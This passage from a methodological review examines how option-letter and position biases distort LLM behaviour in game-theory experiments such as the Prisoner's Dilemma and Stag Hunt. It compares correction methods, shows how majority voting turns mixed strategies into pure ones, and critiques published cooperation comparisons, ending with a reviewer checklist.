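PriDe needs the model's probabilities. These were not available for GPT-3.5-turbo, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them from 100 sampled answers. When PriDe uses 5 percent of the questions to estimate the bias, it increases the number of calls by 15 percent for questions with four options and by 5 percent for questions with two.

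In Zheng and colleagues' exam tests, the estimated prior hardly changed when they used between 2 and 20 percent of the questions to estimate it. A prior estimated on one subject also worked reasonably well on others, although accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence. This is good evidence that PriDe works on exams, but they didn't test it on games.

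### Asking under several orders and combining the answers

The simplest correction is to ask the same question with the options in every order and average each option's probability. Because n options have n! orders, which quickly becomes too many to test, Zheng and colleagues also used a version with only n rotations of the list. A two-action game has only two orders, or four prompts if the letters are swapped as well. The probabilities can be estimated from sampled replies, so this works with any model.

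However, the average can differ from how often the model would cooperate without the bias. Suppose the payoffs contribute −2 to the log-odds of cooperating, while letter and position together add 3 in one prompt and subtract 3 in the other. The model then cooperates 73 percent of the time in one prompt and 0.7 percent in the other, for an average of 37 percent. Without the bias, it would cooperate only 12 percent of the time. Averaging the log-odds of 1 and −5 instead gives −2, which corresponds to 12 percent. Zheng and colleagues noticed a related effect in their exam tests, where averaging probabilities made the models' answers look much less confident.

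Averaging log-odds fails if the experimenter has only sampled replies to work from and they are all the same. In one dilemma from *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 draws under both arrangements. Each option's observed rate is therefore 0 percent under one arrangement and 100 percent under the other, and the log-odds of both rates are infinite.

Token probabilities might still reveal which option the model preferred. If a model gave B a probability of 0.999 when B named one option and 0.99 when it named the other, half the difference in log-odds would be about 1.16, which corresponds to choosing the first of those options 76 percent of the time. But this estimate depends on tiny differences between probabilities near 1, so a small change in wording could easily reverse it.

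### Eight methods tested on one model

Liu and colleagues made the most recent comparison, in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (November 2026). They trained a decision model from Qwen3-1.7B and then applied eight methods to the same design. The tests, none of which was a game, covered three sets of exam questions, three sets of requests that the model had to sort by what the user wanted, and one set of web navigation tasks.

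The accuracy drop in the table is the average accuracy minus the share of questions that the model answered correctly in every tested order. A drop of zero means order made no difference.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy drop | Cost of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 1 pass |
| PriDe | 67.9% | 12.5 points | 1 pass, plus estimating the prior |
| A separate temperature for each position | 68.0% | 10.4 points | 1 pass |
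| Two rounds of training with new orders | 68.6% | 9.8 points | 1 pass |
| Average over 8 random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 points | 8 passes |
| Shortlist, then average over rotations | 68.5% | 0 | 14 to 32 times the tokens |
| Encode each option apart from the question | 60.5% | 0 | Same number of tokens |
| Tree attention | 67.9% | 0 | 1 pass |

The remaining method averages over rotations of the full list. Liu and colleagues ran it on only five of the seven sets because of its cost.

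PriDe made the accuracy drop larger. Most of the increase came from three small sets with at least 60 options per question, where the estimated prior was probably noisy. On the other four sets, the drop changed by at most 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that their model's sensitivity came mainly from individual questions rather than from a general preference for certain positions, which a shared correction could remove. Qwen's answers in a game follow the same pattern at k = 2 and k = 4. Liu and colleagues used PriDe to correct for position, so their result doesn't show that it fails for letters.

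Tree attention is the design introduced earlier, which puts each option in a separate branch that cannot attend to the others. Every branch starts with the same position number, so the model receives no information about which option came first. A final token then attends to all the branches to produce the probabilities.

Encoding each option without the question also removed the order effect, but it lowered average accuracy by 7.4 points. It did especially badly on questions that asked which option was *not* true. Tree attention avoided this loss because its branches can still use the question. But it made each training step about 20 percent slower and raised the median response time on long documents from 413 to 598 milliseconds.

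Tree attention is the strongest method in this comparison for someone with access to a model's internals. In a matrix game, though, all branches would have to share the payoff table, which lists the actions in some order, so an order bias could remain. The branch for J would also still contain the letter J, so a letter preference could remain too.

The scores may also be a poor guide to close choices in games. On one set of user requests, option order lowered the uncorrected model's score by only 0.8 points with four options, compared with 11.0 points with 60. The effect may not be as small in games with two actions, because those requests had right answers, whereas the largest order effects in Foster's experiment came from games in which neither action was better.

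### Changing the prompt or the answer format

An experimenter without access to probabilities can try to change what the model reads or writes. Instead of asking for a letter, the prompt can ask the model to describe its action:

"You and another player each pick one of two actions. One action earns you 3 points if the other player also picks it and 0 otherwise. The other action earns you 1 point if the other player also picks it and 5 otherwise. The other player faces the same rules. Reply with the points for the action you pick."

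The model now answers "3 or 0" or "1 or 5". The evidence for this format comes from multiple-choice tests. Removing the letters nearly eliminated GPT-3.5-turbo's bias on MMLU and lowered its bias measure from 3.3 to 0.6 on ARC, a set of science questions, while hardly changing its accuracy. But most of the open models that Zheng and colleagues tested became less accurate, because the team had to compare the probabilities of whole answers. The team doesn't recommend removing the letters as a practical remedy.

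Foster, Herr and colleagues, and Sobotka and colleagues all asked for letters, so their game experiments can't show whether descriptions work better. Descriptions also have a drawback specific to games. An experimenter can swap J and F between the actions, but "3 or 0" always describes cooperation, so the experimenter can't use a swap to detect a tendency to write "3" or avoid "1".

Telling the model to be unbiased takes less computation but did not reduce bias in the exam tests. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias, its bias measure rose from 5.5 to 6.1 on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC.

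Two other prompt changes have been tested in games, and each helped only partly. Asking for written reasoning reduced letter preferences in Foster's experiment but strengthened position bias at ties. Adding the decoded belief about the opponent to the prompt weakened Llama's preference for A but did not consistently improve its score.

Of the ways to reduce bias in games, giving the model random numbers from an outside source has the clearest evidence. Without a random-number tool, the six models Foster tested usually chose the more likely action when he told them to follow stated probabilities. With the tool, all six followed the probabilities closely. The tool solves the problem of carrying out a mixed strategy, but not of choosing one. In matching pennies, some models stopped using it as their own prize grew and just played the action with the large prize. Foster therefore recommends testing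 separately whether a model picks the right probabilities and whether it can follow them.

A model without such a tool can try to produce its own randomness. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) uses a rock-paper-scissors prompt that has the model write a complicated random string, then use all of it to pick a move with the equilibrium probabilities. For instance, the model could turn the characters into numbers, add them up and take the remainder after dividing by three. This only requires a longer reply. But the same biased model writes the string, so an experimenter still has to check how often each move appears and whether one move predicts the next.

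### How voting turns a mixed strategy into a pure one

Instead of averaging probabilities, software can ask the model several times with the options in different orders and take the majority answer. This makes sense on an exam, because if each reply is right with probability 0.6 and the replies are independent, the majority of nine is right about 73 percent of the time.

In a game, the less common answer may be part of the strategy. In Foster's game at k = 4, Column should play Left with probability 1/4. Suppose a model does this under every label and order, so it has no bias to remove. The table shows how a majority vote would change its play.

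| Replies in each vote | Column plays Left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 11 | 3% |
| 25 | 0.3% |

When a single reply from the model decides Column's action at a $100 base prize, Row expects $175 from either action, so it can't gain by favoring one. When a vote of 11 replies decides it, Row expects about $197 from Bottom and $110 from Top. If Row notices this and always plays Bottom, Column earns about $103 a round, compared with $150 in equilibrium. Averaging the model's probabilities and choosing the most likely action is even worse, because Column would never play Left.

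*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested models in rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against an opponent that could query the model and always played the best reply to what it found. Alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and people's preferences, seemed to make models easier to beat. Aligned models may already be too predictable, and voting makes them more so.

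An even number of votes can also produce ties. A model that always takes the first option will vote once for each action when asked in both orders, so the tie-breaking rule decides every move. Using the first reply to break ties restores the bias, while flipping a coin leaves the model with no influence on the choice.

Software can avoid turning a mixture into a pure strategy by picking one prompt variant at random for each decision and acting on a single reply. This gives each action the same probability as averaging over all the variants and drawing from the average, but it takes only one call. The software, not the model, has to make the random pick.

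When Gemma answered immediately as Row with k = 4 and the $100 prize, it always named the first option, so randomizing the option order would make it play Top half the time, as the equilibrium requires. An opponent who couldn't see the order couldn't predict its moves. But a player with the same habit in a Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate half the time, however much it could gain by defecting.

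## Judging published claims about cooperation

Studies of these games often go beyond reporting a cooperation rate and conclude that models are cooperative by disposition, that they resemble people, or that one company's models cooperate more than another's. The controls described so far can rule out some explanations for these results, but others remain even when a study balances its letters and listing order.

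### Cooperation or attraction to a large payoff

Two 2023 papers, *MAgIC* by Xu and colleagues and *Playing games with GPT* by Brookins and DeBacker, found that models cooperated more often than people, which suggested a general tendency to cooperate. Herr and colleagues dispute this conclusion. They think the models were drawn to whichever action could lead to the largest gain, even when it was not the best choice.

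In the paper's own counterbalanced prompts, GPT-4o's immediate answers were cooperative 76 percent of the time in the Stag Hunt and 72 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stag Hunt can't test the objection because a generous player and a greedy one both have reason to hunt stag. If both players hunt stag, each gets 5 points, which is the largest payoff for one player and gives the largest total for the pair.

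In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the largest personal payoff came from defecting alone (3 points), while the largest total came from mutual cooperation (2 points each). The objection therefore explains GPT-4o's choices only if the model favored the largest total, and a player who cares about both people's points would make the same choices.

Better evidence comes from the half of the prompts that told the model to prioritise its own gain. Even if GPT-4o always cooperated in the other half, it must have cooperated in at least 44 percent of the self-interested runs to average 72 percent overall. Defection dominates for a player who wants only its own points, so in many of these runs the model ignored either the instruction or the payoffs. This is a good reason not to read the rate as a considered preference, but a habit of cooperating regardless of instructions or payoffs would explain it just as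 well as an attraction to large totals would.

GPT-4o's rate also depended on the format. In a smaller test of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperated in 70 percent of its immediate answers when the payoffs were written in sentences and 38 percent when they were written in computer code. When it reasoned first, naming the game lowered the rate from 63 to 30 percent. These prompts were also counterbalanced, and a constant preference for a letter or position can't move a balanced average from one side of 50 percent to the other.

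A more direct test of the objection is the game in which three of the models tested by Pal and colleagues always opened with L, even at x = 10. Every outcome gave the two players 20 points in total, and the largest personal payoff went to a player who chose R against L. A large joint or personal payoff therefore cannot explain those openings, although a bias towards L or the first option still could.

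### GPT-4o compared with people

Herr and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with people, using data from *Intuition and deliberation in the stag hunt game* by Belloc and colleagues (2019). In that experiment, 88 participants each played four games with ten seconds to decide, and another 97 each played four games without a time limit. A meant hare and B meant stag. Given similar instructions, GPT-4o played 400 games with immediate answers and 400 with reasoning. It then played a version in which A meant stag and B meant hare.

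| Share choosing B | B means stag | B means hare |
|---|---|---|
| People, ten-second limit | 62% | Not tested |
| People, no limit | 52.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o, average | 97.5% | 87.7% |

GPT-4o mostly chose B whatever B meant, so its cooperation rate fell from 97.5 percent in the first column to about 12 percent in the second. In the first column alone, it seems to cooperate as most people did, only more often. Agreement with people in one version is no evidence that the model chose for the same reasons.

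Averaging the two versions would also be misleading. The average cooperation rate is 55 percent, close to the 52.5 percent for people without a time limit, but GPT-4o's rate was far from 55 percent in both versions.

A always came first, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-4o favoured B because of the letter or because it was the second option. It also can't show that people are free of the same bias, since they never saw the swapped labels. Herr and colleagues acknowledge that people's slight lean towards B might come from the order, the payoffs or something else. A fair comparison would give people and the model both letter assignments in both orders.

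### Differences between companies and generations

Affonso's April 2026 study avoids this problem by randomizing the letters and the order of the options. Its cooperation rates range from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano (95 percent confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9) to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 (63.8 to 79.3). Under random assignment, a letter preference or position bias would pull each rate towards 50 percent and narrow this gap.

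First-round choices support the same conclusion, and no earlier moves could have influenced them. The four larger Claude models cooperated in every first round, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 2.4 percent of them. A model that chose by letter or position would have cooperated in about half.

The differences between generations are less clear-cut. In the next table, the models in each row faced the same kinds of opponents. The smaller models played against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the larger ones played only against fixed strategies.

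| Models, from older to newer | Cooperation rate | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50.3 → 38.5 → 6.3% | Models and fixed strategies |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 | 53.7 → 23.0 → 48.4% | Fixed strategies |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | 8.3 → 28.5 → 56.8% | Models and fixed strategies |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 56.2 → 35.7% | Fixed strategies |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 | 69.0 → 70.9% | Fixed strategies |

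Affonso reports that cooperation fell across OpenAI's generations and rose across Google's. Both trends appear in the smaller models, but cooperation in OpenAI's larger models fell and then mostly recovered, and Google's newest Pro model cooperated less than the one before it. This is strong evidence that a new version can behave very differently from the old one, but weak evidence of a steady trend at either company.

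Affonso also calls the provider the dominant predictor of cooperation. That fits the larger Claude models, whose cooperation rates all fall between 69.0 and 71.5 percent. The next highest rates among models with the same opponents are 56.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 53.7 percent for GPT-4.1. But OpenAI's models range from 1.5 to 53.7 percent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8 percent, so knowing that a model comes from one of those two companies does little to predict its rate.

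The gap in cooperation rates between Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (71.5 against 39.8 percent) is harder to interpret because their opponents differed. Opponents had just cooperated before 72 percent of Opus's later decisions and 50 percent of Haiku's. Opus cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after cooperation and 4.5 percent after defection, while Haiku's rates were 68.5 and 5.1 percent. If opponents had cooperated half the time with both models, these rates would give about 49 percent cooperation for Opus and 37 percent for Haiku, a gap of 12 points instead of 32. This rough correction probably removes too much of the gap, since a model that cooperates more also gets more cooperation from players such as tit-for-tat.

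It is also unclear how much each reported percentage reflects the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper's opening figure presents 71.5 percent as a Prisoner's Dilemma rate, but the note to the full table describes it as an average over ten games. In four of those games, players choose an amount, such as how many tokens to contribute, so their answers don't involve letters.

Labels don't easily explain one finding from the final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 percent of ninth rounds but in no tenth rounds, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 percent of tenth rounds. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be an end in itself for the Claude models, but grants that they may just not reason backwards from the last round. The choices alone are consistent with both explanations.

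Randomising the option letters and their order also leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. Affonso planned tests with cover stories, different goals and personality prompts but did not run them at scale. Such changes can have large effects. For example, one sentence about maximising points ended all of Claude Sonnet 4's first-round cooperation.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, found an effect of similar size without changing the goal. They gave two copies of a model the same persona for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and varied only how the prompt presented it. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 percent of rounds with a plain presentation and 23.0 percent with a descriptive one, averaged over 30 games each. This gap is larger than the one between the most and least cooperative models in Affonso's study. Changing the format shifted cooperation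 by up to 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but by at most 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2, so it could also reorder a ranking of models. Affonso's prompts had no personas, so it is unclear whether that ranking would change.

### A study in which A always means cooperation

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, pairs of small models played ten-round games, with or without sending each other a short message before each choice. The messages were not binding and did not directly affect payoffs, which economists call cheap talk. The team tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B in four games and six settings, with 100 pairs for each combination.

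Messages reduced the average rate at which the models switched actions between rounds from 63.8 to 18.9 percent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperation rate rose from 58.6 to 82.1 percent. However, the cooperative action was always labeled A and listed first, and the payoff lines always appeared in the same order.

A constant preference for A distorts some comparisons more than others. If it adds the same amount to the log-odds of cooperating with and without messages, it changes the apparent size of the difference but can't turn a fall into a rise. Suppose the preference added 1 to the log-odds in both conditions. Removing it would change the rates from 58.6 and 82.1 percent to about 34 and 63 percent, a rise of 29 points instead of 23. Removing a preference of 3 would change them to about 7 and 19 percent, a rise of only 12 points. These figures are only illustrative because they treat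 the averages as the rates of a single model.

| Comparison | What a constant preference for A could do |
|---|---|
| One model with and without messages | Change the size of the difference but not its direction |
| One model in two games | Change the size of the difference but not its direction |
| Two models in the same game | Create, hide or reverse a difference |
| One cooperation rate against 50 percent or a human rate | Create, hide or reverse a difference |

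Without messages, Gemma cooperated in 71.8 percent of Prisoner's Dilemma choices and Qwen in 43.7 percent. This difference may mean that Gemma is more cooperative or that it has a stronger bias toward answering A.

The first row of the table also assumes that messages don't change the preference itself. This is doubtful because added text can change the probability of a letter. The team tested this by inserting unrelated sentences about the sky and grass. For Qwen, these sentences lowered the expected rate of switching by 7.4 points, compared with 12.9 for the partner's real message, so some of the effect seems to come from the mere presence of extra text.

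The high rate of switching without messages is less open to doubt, because a fixed preference for A can't explain it. A player who ignores earlier rounds and picks A with a fixed probability p switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half, but Qwen switched in 94.4 percent of cases across the four games. A tendency to avoid repeating the last letter could explain the switching, as the paper acknowledges. Testing this would require presenting the earlier rounds differently.

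Qwen's low switching rate with messages may simply reflect how often it chose A. It did so in 90.5 percent of its Prisoner's Dilemma decisions with messages. A player who chose A that often and ignored the history would switch about 17 percent of the time, and Qwen switched 13.1 percent of the time. The messages may have made Qwen commit to cooperation or strengthened its preference for the label A. Repeating the experiment with B as the cooperative action, in both listing orders, would distinguish these explanations.

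### How a first-round artifact grows

The calculations above treat each decision separately, but in a repeated game the first choice can affect later ones. Suppose two players cooperate permanently only if both cooperate in round one. If each does so independently with probability p, lasting cooperation has probability p². Garcia Segura and colleagues aimed for a range of 0.25 to 0.75 for p in their search of 325 letter pairs. Lowering p from the top of that range to the bottom cuts the probability of lasting cooperation from 56 to 6 percent.

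The players' starting probabilities differ by a factor of three, and the chances of lasting cooperation differ by a factor of nine. The artifact also persists under this unforgiving rule, so a 50-point difference in round one changes the ten-round average by about 50 points. It would change the average by only 5 points if later rounds didn't depend on the first.

A more forgiving strategy weakens the effect. Let a be the probability that a player cooperates after the other cooperated, and b the probability after the other defected. If both players use the same a and b and respond only to the last move, then

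next cooperation rate = b + (a − b) × current cooperation rate.

Two groups of games that start 50 points apart will be 50 × (a − b)⁹ points apart in round ten. Tit-for-tat has a = 1 and b = 0, so the gap stays at 50 points. Forgiving some defections raises b, which shrinks the gap every round.

| Rule after round one | Round ten, starting at 75% | Round ten, starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate only if both did in round one | 56% | 6% |
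| Tit-for-tat | 75% | 25% |
| Tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in ten | 90% | 71% |
| Tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in three | 99% | 98% |

In Affonso's results, the difference a − b was 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.49 for GPT-4o Mini. If two copies of each model followed these rates, a 50-point gap in round one would shrink to about 16 points by round ten for Opus and to almost zero for GPT-4o Mini. These figures are rough because the rates are averages over many games and opponents, and a real model can respond to more than the last move.

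Ye and colleagues found that interaction between copies of a model can make a prompt's effect larger or smaller. Changing the persona format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four fixed strategies and by 75.2 points when two copies played each other. For DeepSeek V3.2, the effect was about 9 points smaller between copies than against the fixed strategies. The persona stayed in the prompt throughout the game, so this was more than a first-round artifact.

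Counterbalancing doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose each player's probability of cooperating at the start is 0.75 under one letter assignment and 0.25 under the other. If both players always share an assignment, lasting cooperation averages (56 + 6)/2 = 31 percent, compared with 25 percent for two unbiased players with a probability of 0.50. Drawing each player's assignment separately restores the average to 25 percent, because some pairs then combine 0.75 with 0.25. The experimenter still has to report first-round choices, since readers can't tell from a ten-round average how a difference began.

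### Questions for a reviewer

1. **What does the claim compare?** A claim that messages raise one model's cooperation can survive fixed labels, at least in its direction. A claim about the level of cooperation, or about which of two models cooperates more, can't be accepted until the next question has a good answer.

2. **Did each letter name each action, and did each action appear in each position, equally often?** If not, the reviewer should ask for the missing variants. A result that reverses in them is an artifact.

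3. **How much do the separate variants differ?** If they all lie close to the average, the average describes the model's choices. If some are near 0 and others near 100 percent, the model was choosing by letter or position, and the claim about cooperation fails.

4. **Do the choices change when the payoffs or the number of future rounds change?** If they do while the labels stay fixed, the model is using information about the game. If they don't, even a perfectly balanced cooperation rate is no evidence of strategic reasoning.

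5. **Did the models face the same opponents and instructions?** If not, a ranking may reflect the company they kept. Comparing responses to identical prepared histories could rescue it.

6. **In a repeated game, is the difference already there in the first round?** If it is, the reviewer should check whether letters or order caused it. If it appears only later, the models may respond differently to the same history, or a small early difference may have grown. Prepared histories can distinguish these cases too.

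7. **Does the result hold with another format, story or stated goal?** If it does, the claim can cover more than one prompt. If it reverses, the finding is about the prompt that produced it.

8. **Would another motive lead to the same choices?** If attraction to a large total predicts them as well as concern for the other player does, the cooperation rate can stand, but the paper should drop its explanation of why the model cooperated.
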